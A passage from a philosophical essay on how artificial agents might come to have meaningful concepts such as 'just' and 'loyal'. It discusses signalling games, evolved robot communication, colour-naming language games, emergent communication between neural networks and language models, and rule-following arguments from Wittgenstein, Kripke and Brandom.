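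Daniel Dennett responds to this kind of objection by arguing that human functions are derived too. According to Dimen's (2025) summary, he holds that our intentionality is as derived as a simple machine's, except that our designer is "Mother Nature". This removes the contrast between people and machines, but evolution is a designer only metaphorically. It doesn't understand the functions it produces, whereas raters understand what they are looking for.

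Sheepdogs are a better counterexample. Breeders chose which dogs to mate with a clear purpose, yet a sheepdog's perception of a sheep is surely its own, not the breeder's. So deliberate selection doesn't by itself make content derived. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish how a state got its meaning from whether it now has meaning independently of interpreters.

The sheepdog example also shows which part of Cojocariu's objection remains. A dog may run into a fence if it misjudges where the sheep are, whether or not a breeder is watching. But a model that misjudges what is just may face only the raters' disapproval, and perhaps not even that if they make the same mistake.

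### Contents that match no human concept

All of this assumes a model's state represents something we have a word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their 2026 commentary that the contents of a model's states may be partly or entirely "alien". Very different pressures shaped models and people, so a model may track features that matter for prediction or reward but that people have never had a reason to name.

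Othello-GPT is a mild example of a network whose concepts differ from the ones we would expect. People usually describe the discs as black or white, but the network's directions encode "mine" and "yours", which swap with every turn. This was easy to translate because researchers know the rules of Othello. A state shaped by fine-tuning might track something like "a division that an attentive stranger would not complain about". It would be active for most fair divisions and for unfair ones that nobody is likely to notice. If that is its content, its response to the false record of hours is accurate rather than an error about justice, and we would be wrong to translate the state as "just".

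A probe trained on human labels for fairness would find a useful direction even if the model's own category only overlapped with fairness, so researchers could easily miss the difference. They would learn more by also starting from a state and looking for the cases that activate it, including cases where fairness, approval and wording don't coincide. They could then alter the state and see which of the model's answers change, as Nanda and colleagues did with the discs.

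## Meaning from evolution among signalling agents

An explanation of how anything first came to mean *fair* has to start with agents for whom no signal means anything, so it can't rely on the approval of raters who already understand "fair". In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis described a simple game in which arbitrary signals can acquire a shared use. Brian Skyrms later replaced Lewis's rational players with evolving populations, whose members don't need to understand anything.

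### A whistle, a clap and a partner who may defect

Suppose a scout can see whether a possible trading partner will keep faith or defect, but a trader can't. The scout can whistle or clap, and the trader then trusts or refuses the partner. If the trader trusts a faithful partner or refuses a defector, scout and trader both get a payoff of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

The scout (the sender) has four possible strategies, and so does the trader (the receiver). If partners are equally likely to keep faith or defect, the average payoffs are:

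| | R1: trust a whistle, refuse a clap | R2: refuse a whistle, trust a clap | R3: always trust | R4: always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: whistle for faith, clap for defection | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S2: clap for faith, whistle for defection | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S3: always whistle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S4: always clap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

S1 with R1 and S2 with R2 are *signalling systems*, pairs of strategies under which each signal reliably leads to the act that suits the state of the world. The two systems work equally well, so a whistle is not inherently the right sound for faith.

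In the evolutionary version, there is a large population of scouts and another of traders, and they meet at random. Let xᵢ be the share of scouts who use strategy Sᵢ, W(Sᵢ) the average payoff of that strategy against the current traders, and W(S) the average payoff of all scouts. The *replicator equation* is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [W(Sᵢ) − W(S)],

and the same equation holds for traders. A strategy spreads if it does better than average, whether because its users have more offspring or because others imitate them.

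Suppose 40% of scouts use S1 and 20% use each of the other three strategies, and traders are split the same way, with 40% using R1. S1 then earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, S2 earns 0.4, and the other two earn 0.5. The average is 0.52, so S1 grows while the rest shrink. Each of S1 and R1 earns more as the other becomes more common, so they spread together. If S2 and R2 had started with the same advantage, claps would have ended up as the signal for faith.

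Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of the states. For a state s, this is

log₂( P(s | signal) / P(s) ),

averaged over the states according to their probabilities after the signal. In the starting population, a whistle raises the probability of faith only from 0.5 to 0.6, which gives about 0.03 bits. Once everyone uses S1 and R1, it raises the probability to 1 and carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Selection has created information that was not there at the start.

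Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, show that this outcome is almost inevitable in the smallest game. The average payoff never falls, so every population eventually settles into a fixed mix of strategies, and only the two signalling systems are stable. In a population that ignores signals, for example, everyone earns 0.5. A few newcomers using S1 and R1 also earn 0.5 with the existing population but earn 1 with each other, so they spread.

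### When evolution stalls

The result depends on faith and defection being equally likely. If 90% of partners keep faith, a trader who ignores all signals and always trusts earns 0.9. If scouts whistle and clap at random, a trader who listens to them refuses half of all partners, most of them faithful, and earns only 0.5. *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* explains that evolution then sometimes reaches a signalling system and sometimes gets stuck without one, which happens more often as the gap between the two probabilities grows. A warning about betrayal may therefore fail to evolve where betrayal is rare, even though everyone would benefit from it.

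Having more than two states causes another problem. Suppose a partner may also deliver late, and there are three signals and three acts. Scouts might use one signal for both faith and defection, and use the other two interchangeably for lateness. Traders then respond correctly to lateness but must guess between trusting and refusing when they receive the shared signal, so the average payoff is 2/3. This *partial pooling* can persist because a scout who uses one of the lateness signals for defection will mislead the existing traders. In simulations by Huttegger and colleagues, about 4.7% of starting populations ended this way.

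Random mutation helps. With a mutation rate of 1% or 0.1%, every simulated infinite population with three states came close to a signalling system. In finite populations, chance matters more. The table shows how often populations with three states reached a signalling system or came close to one:

| Scouts and traders, each | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93% | 94% | 98% |
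| 1,000 | 86% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 41% | 63% | 80% |

Mutation also keeps communication imperfect, since some agents are always trying out other strategies. At a mutation rate of 5%, the average payoff in the successful runs was about 0.9 instead of 1.

These signals are also much simpler than sentences. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) points out that receivers in standard models don't interpret the parts of a compound signal separately, even when senders combine the parts systematically. If they lose the information from one part, they lose the rest. The paper presents receivers that do learn from the parts. An agent would need this ability to understand "loyal judge" after learning "loyal friend" and "just judge".

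### Can a whistle be false?

Skyrms also describes a signal's content as the list of changes the signal makes to the probabilities of the states. A signal excludes a state only if it lowers that state's probability to zero. This makes false signals hard to explain. If scouts sometimes whistle for defectors, a whistle doesn't lower the probability of defection to zero, so it doesn't exclude defection, and a whistle for a defector isn't false.

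*Propositional content in signalling systems* proposes a repair that defines a signal's content as the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which senders use different signals for different states. For a population close to S1 and R1, a whistle means that the partner will keep faith, so a whistle for a defector is false. Like teleosemantics, this account makes error possible by separating what a signal means from what it happens to indicate. It does not determine what a whistle means in a population exactly halfway between the two systems, but it is hard to see what a whistle could mean there.

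Even a perfect whistle could be a statement ("this partner will keep faith") or an instruction ("trust this partner"). At equilibrium it carries one bit about the state and one bit about the act, and nothing in the game separates the two. "Loyal" also describes someone and recommends a response to them, so the whistle may be a primitive version of a thick concept. But someone who understands "loyal" can accept the description and reject the recommendation, as the detective did with the gangster's driver, while a trader who uses R1 can't do this.

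### How signalling could produce convex categories

The scout has only two states to report, but an act can be loyal or just to any degree. *Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) allows for differences of degree by putting the states in a continuous space. The sender sees a point **t** and sends one of a limited number of words, and the receiver responds with a point **i**. Both incur the same loss, which depends on the distance ‖**t** − **i**‖.

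The result requires a space that is itself convex and bounded, and every part of it must have some chance of coming up. The loss must rise with distance, and must not rise more slowly as the distance grows. The main steps of the proof are:

1. Suppose the receiver responds to each word with a fixed point. The sender loses least by choosing the word whose point is nearest to **t**. This divides the space into a Voronoi tessellation, so each word covers a convex region.
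2. Suppose instead that the regions are fixed. The receiver loses least by choosing the best single guess for each region. If the loss is squared distance, this is the average of the points in the region.
3. In a strict equilibrium, either player would do worse by changing strategy. Both conditions must then hold, and the sender must use every word.

In a simple case, acts are spread evenly along an impartiality axis from 0 to 10, and two words divide the axis between them. If the boundary is at K, the best guesses are K/2 and (10 + K)/2. The boundary must be halfway between these guesses, so K = 5 and the guesses are 2.5 and 7.5.

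Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts are convex regions around prototypes. Jäger (2007), in *The evolution of convex categories*, concluded that we don't have to assume this, because it follows from how communication evolves under very general conditions.

The result also casts doubt on the earlier map of impartiality and standing by one's own, where the boundary between "just" and "loyal" ran along the diagonal. If acts are spread evenly over a square, a two-word system has only two kinds of equilibrium, which divide the square either along a diagonal or into two equal rectangles. With each axis running from 0 to 10, the average squared error is about 11.1 for the diagonal and 10.4 for the rectangles. Jäger and colleagues show that the diagonal is unstable under replicator dynamics. Evolution would therefore tend to produce a pair of words such as "impartial" and "partial", rather than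 "just" and "loyal".

Real acts are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If most of them clustered around the two prototypes, a diagonal boundary would separate the clusters and could well be stable. In simulations with uneven distributions, Jäger and colleagues found that languages have fine distinctions among common cases and single words for large regions of rare ones. A community's moral categories would then depend partly on which situations its members often face. Evolution also doesn't always find the best division. In a slightly oblong rectangle, a cut across either pair of sides can be stable, but only one minimises the loss.

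O'Connor's *Evolving Perceptual Categories* adds two qualifications. Elliott Wagner found that categories that don't form a Voronoi tessellation can sometimes be stable too, though this seems less likely when there are many states. More importantly, "distance" in these games only measures how similar the payoffs are. If monkeys can escape leopards and human hunters in the same way, the two belong at the same point in the space, however different they look. Evolved categories can still reflect the world, since similar situations often call for similar actions, but very different situations can end up in the same category.

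This gives an answer to Lokhorst's question about what makes cases morally similar: two acts are similar if the same responses to them benefit the agents. But this may not be the answer we want, because if agents benefit from trusting both a faithful friend and an accomplice who will never talk, the evolved category for "loyal" will include both.

### Taddeo and Floridi's robot

The whistle gets its meaning only when scouts and traders coordinate. Taddeo and Floridi instead want an agent's symbols to have meaning before it communicates, while satisfying zero semantic commitment, their ban on presupposed meanings. In their *action-based semantics*, the first meanings of an agent's symbols are the internal states that its own actions produce.

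Their example is FOTOC, an imaginary robot that moves around a laboratory and consists of two machines. The first machine senses and acts, and each type of action puts it into a particular internal state. The second machine has no contact with the laboratory and reads only the first machine's states, in less detail. A left turn of 32 degrees, for instance, might register only as a left turn. The second machine then takes an unused symbol from a stock, pairs it with the state and stores the pair. It reuses that symbol when a similar state arrives later. If e is an interaction with the environment and f(e) is the state it produces in the first machine, the second machine maps that state to the symbol g(f(e)).

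The earliest agents might pair the same symbol with different states at different times. Taddeo and Floridi suggest that these agents could learn consistent pairings by *Hebb's rule*, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together. The pairings an agent uses most often would gradually become fixed.

They use *local selection* to explain why agents would follow Hebb's rule. Each agent gets its energy from its own part of the environment, and some parts provide more energy to agents that form stable pairings. Agents with the same skill in the same place have to share the energy, which lets a variety of solutions survive.

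The agents develop shared symbols last. They need food and have to hide from three kinds of predator. One agent produces a symbol, and another responds by opening its mouth or hiding. Agents that respond appropriately are more likely to survive, and they learn to connect the symbol they received with their own internal state. After many exchanges between different pairs, the population has a common vocabulary.

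### Do goals bring meaning in from outside?

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, objects that FOTOC needs goals for anything it does to count as success. Without them, it has no more meaning than a sunflower turning towards the sun. But the goals would have to be built in or supplied from outside, and Taddeo and Floridi had rejected rival solutions for that reason.

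The evolutionary part of the proposal makes the objection more pressing, because in a simulation a programmer writes the *fitness function*, the rule that determines which agents reproduce. A programmer who gives extra energy to agents with stable pairings has decided what counts as success. Taddeo and Floridi reply that the agents merely adapt to a bias in their environment, without a supervisor or an agent that already understands symbols.

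A better reply is that a goal is not in itself a meaning. Müller himself says that plants have goals but no semantics. An agent could therefore start with a need for energy but no symbol that means "energy", and natural selection can provide such needs without understanding anything. This reply defends evolutionary accounts in general, but if Taddeo and Floridi use it, they can no longer dismiss their rivals merely for building in a standard of success.

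The reply also doesn't work for every fitness function. If a programmer rewards agents for acts that a panel judges to be just, the programmer has supplied the panel's concept of justice, rather than only a need, as a reward for reaching a battery would.

Action-based semantics also has trouble explaining error. Taddeo and Floridi say that an action provides the meaning of its symbol even if the robot performs the action incorrectly. Nothing at this stage would count as misusing the symbol, and a symbol that can't be misused doesn't seem to represent anything. Shared use could later provide a standard for correct use, since a hearer that opens its mouth when a predator approaches has made a harmful mistake. But then the meaning would come largely from communication, as in Lewis's game. "Loyal" could only get its meaning at that stage anyway, because it applies to other agents' conduct as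 well as one's own.

### Robots that signal honestly, and robots that don't

Unlike the scouts and traders, real signallers often want different things. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, tested what happens when signalling can harm the signaller. They simulated 100 colonies of ten robots over 500 generations. Each colony searched an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and the robots could tell them apart only at close range. The robots could also emit blue light. For each twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food might be pushed away from it.

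The robots began with random neural networks. In some colonies all ten were genetically identical, and in others they were unrelated. The researchers also varied whether they selected the best individual robots or robots from the best colonies, and ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

Related robots that evolved under colony selection developed useful signals. In 12 of the 20 runs, robots lit up near the food, and other robots approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those, other robots avoided the light. The two systems differed from Lewis's in that one worked better than the other. Robots that signalled food scored 260 on average, against 197 for those that signalled poison. But no colony switched systems in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have ruined communication.

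Communication also improved performance when only one of the two conditions held, but the poison signal was less reliable. Related robots under colony selection emitted light 82% of the time when they detected poison, compared with 18% for related robots under individual selection and 24% for unrelated robots under colony selection.

Unrelated robots under individual selection did worse than similar robots whose lights the researchers had disabled. The robots with working lights tended to emit light far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs other robots still approached the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots first emitted light at random. Since robots gathered near food, there was more blue light there, and approaching it helped robots find food. Once robots did this, emitting light away from food drew competitors away. The attraction to blue light weakened over the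 last 200 generations, as expected if the light was becoming less useful.

The researchers call this deception, but the misleading light may not have been *false*. In these colonies, blue light near food was at first a side effect of crowding, and no robot had been selected for producing it there. The light may have been a trace of the robots' presence, like a footprint, rather than a statement that could be false.

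The experiment shows that signals can become useful without anyone assigning them a meaning, although people chose the score, as they did for Howard and Muntean's evolved moral agent. It also suggests that a signal for loyalty would need some protection against abuse, because a traitor gains by seeming loyal. Floreano and colleagues mention reciprocity and reputation as possible explanations for costly cooperation among people, who often communicate with non-relatives.

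### Dividing a cake

Skyrms also used evolution to explain a habit that looks like justice. In his model, two agents each demand a share of a cake. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they demanded. Otherwise neither gets anything. In his simulations with a cake of ten slices, about 62% of random starting populations ended with everyone demanding half. Most of the others ended in a mixture, such as some agents demanding four slices and others demanding six.

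A version with only three possible demands (a third, a half and two thirds) shows why mixtures can survive. Suppose half the population is modest and demands a third, while the other half is greedy and demands two thirds. Modest agents always get 1/3. Greedy agents get 2/3 when they meet a modest agent and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average 1/3. A newcomer who demands half gets 1/2 from modest agents and nothing from greedy ones, for an average of only 1/4. Equal division therefore can't spread from a few newcomers, although everyone would be better off if all agents adopted it.

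The result changes if agents tend to meet others like themselves, perhaps because they live near their relatives. Suppose each agent meets its own type with probability e and a random member of the population otherwise. The modest agents still get 1/3, and in the new balance the greedy ones do too. A rare agent who demands half now gets

1/4 + e/2,

which is more than 1/3 when e is greater than 1/6. Above that level, every population that starts with all three types ends in equal division. But if greedy agents can seek out modest ones, the unequal mixture becomes easier to maintain.

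An evolved habit of demanding half is not a concept of justice. These agents have no signal for fairness, and no internal state that tracks whether a division is fair. They don't object when other agents are treated unfairly. The game also leaves out most of what people disagree about when they argue over fairness. Neither agent baked the cake, needs it more or worked longer for it, so there is no reason to favour an unequal split. Agents that always demanded half would demand 6 of the 12 coins even if their partner had worked twice as long, without having considered whether it would be fairer for the partner to get 8.

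Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, is more optimistic, arguing that evolution is the most promising way to develop artificial moral agents. He also argues that evolved agents would probably respond to some moral reasons even if they were not full moral agents. The cake game shows why this second claim would be hard to establish. An agent that demands half may be responding to fairness or only to what has succeeded before, and it would behave the same way in either case as long as fair demands are the ones that succeed.

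### What would an evolved moral signal mean?

Suppose agents in the cake game whistle when someone demands more than half, and others then refuse to deal with the greedy agent. If this keeps greedy agents rare, selection could preserve both the whistle and the response. The whistle would then carry information about conduct and have a function.

William Harms argued in 2000 that an adaptationist theory of meaning can give such signals objective truth conditions. These conditions depend on the signalling system's history, so they are relative to a species but not to anyone's opinion. A whistle at someone who demanded only a third would be false even if every agent whistled too.

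In 2012 Neil Sinclair applied teleosemantics to moral judgments and concluded that such judgments both describe things and direct action. On this view, the whistle would mean something like both "this agent demanded too much" and "don't deal with this agent". Sinclair thought this left more to explain for the view that moral judgments are basically descriptions than for the view that they basically express attitudes, but he didn't think it proved either view.

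One could object that the whistle means only "this undermines cooperation", not "this is unjust", because its effect on cooperation explains why it survived. A defender can reply that these might be two descriptions of the same property, just as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew chemistry. Agents wouldn't need a theory of cooperation to have a word for what undermines it.

This reply fails if cooperation can be stable without being just, and the cake game suggests that it can. Suppose there are two castes and every exchange is between a member of each. The upper caste always demands two thirds and the lower caste a third. No cake goes to waste, and anyone who changes their demand while everyone else keeps theirs does worse. A whistle at lower-caste members who demand half could help keep this arrangement stable. It would have the same kind of history as the whistle against greed,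 but few people would translate it as "unjust".

If a signal's history determines what it describes, the whistle means "demanded more than half" in one population and "demanded more than their caste's share" in the other. Both descriptions could be true, so the two groups would not contradict each other, which is the Moral Twin Earth problem again. Sinclair's directive content partly solves this. When a lower-caste agent asks for half, only the second population's signals direct agents to refuse the deal. The groups would at least disagree about what to do, even if they were describing different things.

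## Meaning from social interaction and shared norms

Evolved signals take generations to change, but two people can settle on a new use of a word within one conversation, and they can notice and fix misunderstandings. Luc Steels, an artificial intelligence researcher, built this kind of repair into his *language games*, routine exchanges in which two agents in a shared setting use words to reach a common goal.

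### Naming colours from scratch

Steels and Belpaeme, in *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*, used such a game in 2005 to study how a group could come to share colour words. Their ten simulated agents start with no words and no colour categories. A round goes as follows:

1. *The scene.* Two agents see the same four colour samples, drawn from 1,269 standard chips. Only the speaker knows which sample is the topic.
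2. *The category.* The speaker looks for a category that fits the topic and none of the other samples. If it has none, the round fails, and the speaker adds a category or adjusts an old one.
3. *The word.* The speaker utters the word it links most strongly to that category. If it has no word yet, it invents one from random syllables.
4. *The guess.* The hearer finds the category it links most strongly to the word and points to the sample that fits best.
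5. *The repair.* If the hearer guesses wrong or doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the topic. The hearer then finds or creates a category that singles out that sample, and links the word to it.

Each category consists of units that respond to colours near a particular point in a three-dimensional colour space. For a colour **x** and a unit centred on **m**, the response is

exp( −½ Σ ((xᵢ − mᵢ)/σ)² ),

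where σ sets how quickly the response fades. It is 1 at the centre, about 0.61 at a distance of σ and about 0.14 at 2σ. A category is therefore a region around one or more typical colours.

A new link between a word and a category has a strength of 0.5. A successful round adds 0.1 to the link, and the hearer takes 0.1 from any other word for the same category. If a hearer links both "wabado" and "bolima" to its category for red at 0.5, one success with "wabado" changes the strengths to 0.6 and 0.4. Agents use their strongest word for a category, which gives that word more chances to gain strength, so one word eventually becomes dominant. Success also strengthens the category behind the word, so talking can change how an agent divides up colours.

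The agents' rate of successful communication rose to about 90%. Steels and Belpaeme also measured how far apart two agents' sets of categories were, where 0 means identical, and compared the result with agents that learned to tell colours apart on their own and agents whose categories evolved genetically:

| Source of the categories | Distance within a population | Distance between populations |
|---|---|---|
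| Learning alone | 9.22–9.83 | 10.14–11.25 |
| Learning through guessing games | 0.30–0.55 | 3.83–6.08 |
| Genetic evolution without words | 0.05–0.40 | 3.67–6.26 |

Agents that learned alone became almost perfect at telling colour samples apart, but they developed different categories. Talking to each other made the categories within a population similar, and a matched comparison of runs with and without words showed the same large effect. Separate populations still developed different categories, even though they had the same colour chips and colour vision, so the shared categories came partly from the history of each group's conversations. Genetic evolution made agents' categories just as similar without any words, but much more slowly.

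The agents may have had an easier task than people do, because all ten had identical colour vision. In *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, Jameson objects that the model leaves out much of the variation among people who categorise colours.

### Has the problem been solved?

Steels (2008) bases the claim in his title, *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, on experiments like this one. He compares them with Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that could obey a command to go to the next room and approach a big pyramid. Shakey's programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" meant for the robot, so the meanings came from them. Training on labelled examples removes the need for this programming, but people still choose the examples and supply the words. In the guessing game, the agents make both the categories and the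 words. Steels takes their success as the objective test, since agents with uncoordinated words could succeed only by chance.

This is a good answer to the charge that designers supplied each word's meaning. The designers did choose the game and what counts as winning, so Müller's objection about built-in goals applies here too, but choosing a goal is not the same as giving words their meanings.

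A bigger limitation is that Steels restricts the claim to "groundable symbols", those whose application can be decided by a perceptual procedure. He sets aside words for abstractions, such as "serendipity", and for cultural meanings, such as "holy water". A camera can't distinguish holy water from tap water, because the difference is that a priest has blessed it. "Loyal" seems to belong in this group, since a camera can't distinguish a faithful friend at a hospital bed from a visitor hoping to inherit.

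Harnad (2005) objects in *Language and the game of life* that colours are not typical of categories and that language is more than naming. He thinks language evolved because it let people learn new categories by being told about them, as when someone learns "zebra" from "a horse with stripes". Cangelosi likewise says in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* that the step from tying words directly to things to relating words to each other needs the most research.

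If the agents played the guessing game with scenes of human conduct, the speaker might say "bolima" and point to the friend at the bedside. The hearer would need only a category that separates this scene from the other three, and "sitting by a bed" would do. In the colour game, a word that might mean "bright" or "yellow" becomes clear once a bright blue object appears. A scene that separates "loyal" from "sitting by a bed" might have to show years of friendship. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) examines how far the success of a new shared word depends on perceptual coherence. Loyal acts would be a hard case, because keeping a secret and lending money look nothing alike.

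### Agreement as a fixed point

In the guessing game, the experimenters can check whether a guess was right, but ordinary speakers often stop once they think they understand each other. Warglien and Gärdenfors (2011), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, base a theory of meaning on the point at which speakers reach this understanding. They hold that meanings emerge from communication, when speakers' states of mind become compatible enough for their purposes.

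Let C₁ and C₂ be two people's conceptual spaces. Both must be convex and *compact*, which here means that they have finite size and include their own edges. The two people's states of mind together form a point (a, b) in the combined space C = C₁ × C₂. An exchange of words changes both states, so it acts as a function f from C to itself. The minds meet at a *fixed point*, where

f(a, b) = (a, b)

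and neither person has anything left to adjust. Brouwer's theorem, from 1910, states that every continuous function from a convex, compact set to itself has at least one fixed point.

The reason is easy to see when x and f(x) both lie on a single scale from 0 to 10. Then f(x) − x can't be negative at x = 0 or positive at x = 10. If f has no jumps, the difference must be zero somewhere on the scale, and there f(x) = x.

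Continuity means that a small difference in what people have in mind makes only a small difference to how they respond. Language is made of separate words, so it can't be perfectly continuous, but Warglien and Gärdenfors argue that it can approximate a continuous function by matching one person's prototypes with another's.

The theorem guarantees that a point of agreement exists, but much less than this may suggest. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a limit, from 0 to 10, on how serious an offence a loyal friend should keep quiet about. Ana's limit is 2 and Ben's is 8. All three of these ways of talking are continuous:

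- *They compromise.* Each moves a fifth of the way towards the other, to 3.2 and 6.8, and they eventually settle at 5. If they had started at 2 and 4, they would have settled at 3. Every pair of equal limits is a fixed point, so the theorem doesn't single one out.
- *They are too polite.* Each adopts the other's limit, so they go from (2, 8) to (8, 2) and back again forever. Fixed points exist, but this conversation never reaches one.
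- *They nod.* Each keeps the same limit and assumes that the other agrees. They are at a fixed point already, with limits of 2 and 8.

Warglien and Gärdenfors accept that speakers at a fixed point may mean different things, and compare them to parties who sign a contract but interpret its terms differently. In an American case from 1960, a buyer and a seller had agreed on a delivery of "chicken" but not on which birds the word covered.

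They also argue that a conversation will converge if it keeps narrowing the possibilities. Their result gives a set K of states for which f(K) = K, but K may contain more than one point. For instance, when Ana and Ben keep swapping limits, K can be the entire space.

People can also agree on something false. Warglien and Gärdenfors say that minds can meet "over total fantasies", and that reality matters when something is at stake, as when someone acts on a misunderstanding and suffers for it. They present this as a reply to Putnam, since meanings would be in people's heads after all, once their minds meet. But two people on Twin Earth could agree completely about "water", and that wouldn't make it H₂O. Similarly, if Ana and Ben settle on 5, we can still ask whether a loyal friend should report an offence of 4.

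### Talking successfully about nothing in the picture

Neural networks can also coordinate without learning the concepts people expect. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated an experiment in which a sender and a receiver look at the same two photographs, such as one of a beaver and one of a bayonet. The sender picks one of 100 symbols, and the receiver uses it to guess which photograph is the target. Both get a reward if the guess is right.

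To see what the networks had learned, Bouchacourt and Baroni compared similarities between images in the sender's space, the receiver's space and that of the vision network that supplied their input. They used the rank-correlation method that descends from Laakso and Cottrell's. In successful pairs, the sender's and receiver's spaces correlated at 0.98, but each correlated with the input at only 0.33. In the few pairs that failed to communicate, the spaces stayed closer to the input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input space but −0.27 in the sender's, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

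The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise. Pairs of networks trained with the sender and receiver seeing the same photographs still succeeded 95% of the time, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. In a harder version of the game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, and pairs trained this way still reached 87% on noise. The networks seem to have compared low-level properties of the two inputs instead of learning to recognise what the photographs showed.

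These networks were small by today's standards, but the problem persisted in later work. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) pointed out that agents could win by computing a code from low-level detail, perhaps even from individual pixels. Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found the same drift away from the images with a newer vision network. They prevented it by penalizing the agents during training when their spaces diverged from each other or from the input. The agents then communicated just as well, but did no better at telling apart scenes such as a tree smashed into a car and a car smashed into a tree. The penalty also compares the agents' internal states directly, which people in conversation can't do.

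Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) removed that shortcut in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*. Their agents both speak and listen, and learn only from what they see, the words they exchange and whether each round succeeds. The method works in large populations, and languages in which agents use the same words for the same scenes were easier to learn. But using the same word doesn't prove that agents respond to the same feature. Two managers might call the same employees loyal even though one of them has noticed only who stays late.

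### Conventions among language models

Language models can also develop conventions with each other. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two copies each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy's prompt listed the results of its last five interactions but didn't mention a wider group. Even so, each group settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models tested.

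Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual copies had no initial preference. In one test with only two letters, Q and M, copies of a Llama model chose M 50.8% of the time when they had no memory, which is consistent with chance. By the third interaction, the figure was 56.3%, because the copies responded differently to equivalent histories of Q and M. Groups could also abandon a convention if enough members always used the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

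Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that models asked about the prompt always took it for a game between two players. With only one partner, it would be sensible for a model to stick to its first successful letter, but doing so would make agreement across the group harder. The reply is reasonable, although it can't rule out every influence of training. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) extends the work to much longer games, using response patterns extracted from four models.

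These conventions are real, but they have less content than a scout's whistle, because a trader can learn something about a partner from the whistle and nobody learns anything from the winning letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues define a convention as the outcome that everyone expects when several actions would do equally well. If a group switches from Q to M, someone who still chooses Q will lose points but hasn't made a mistake about anything, whereas calling a traitor loyal seems to be wrong in a stronger sense.

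### Why regular use is not yet correct use

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what makes a use of a word correct. He imagined a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil sincerely replies that this is going on in the same way. The pupil's earlier answers also fit the rule "add 2 up to 1,000, then add 4", so they can't show which continuation is right. The pupil's feeling of having followed the rule can't show it either, because then whatever seemed right to the pupil would be right.

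Saul Kripke argued in 1982 against the view that a word's meaning consists in a speaker's dispositions to use it. Those dispositions determine what the speaker *will* say, including any mistakes, but not what the speaker *should* say. Suppose a language model has applied "loyal" to a thousand people who kept a friend's secret, and the next person keeps secret a friend's plan to poison someone. We could measure how likely the model is to call that person loyal, but we couldn't learn from this whether the word is correct.

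If the correct answer were whatever most speakers would give, a whole community could never be wrong about loyalty, and anyone who criticised its use of the word would be mistaken by definition.

Robert Brandom offers a different account in *Making It Explicit* (1994). A parrot can learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, perhaps as reliably as a person, but a person who says it also takes on a commitment. Someone who calls Ruth loyal is committed to further claims, such as that she won't sell her friend's secrets, and can't consistently claim that she betrayed that friend. Others may repeat the claim on the speaker's authority, or ask for reasons if they doubt it. Brandom describes conversation as keeping score of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to claim. He is concerned with the inferences people *ought* to draw, whereas conceptual role semantics can treat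 a word's role as the inferences they actually draw.

On this account, the majority has no special authority. Each speaker keeps score from their own point of view, and anyone's score can be challenged. This suits "just" and "loyal", but Brandom explains meaning in terms of norms without reducing the norms to anything simpler. Someone who wants to know how norms could arise in a world without any, as Taddeo and Floridi would, will find the explanation incomplete. Teleosemantics does offer a natural source of norms, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. But someone who wrongly calls Ruth disloyal owes others an explanation, and a heart's failure to pump involves no such obligation.

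### Can an artificial learner be corrected?

The hearer in the colour game adjusts after a wrong guess, which is a minimal kind of correction, but it can't object that the speaker used the word badly. Toquebiau and colleagues built this asymmetry into their agents by treating the speaker's choice of word as valid, so only the listener learns after a failed round.

If developers think a language model misuses "disloyal", they can retrain it, adjusting its weights until it answers differently. They could use the same method to make it call every betrayal loyal, and the model would have no part in deciding which change was an improvement. Children don't choose their upbringing either, so this can't by itself disqualify a learner. But children who accept a correction can usually extend it to other cases, withdraw conclusions they drew from the mistake, and later argue that their parents were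 wrong. Retraining counts as correction in this fuller sense only if it leaves the model able to do these things.

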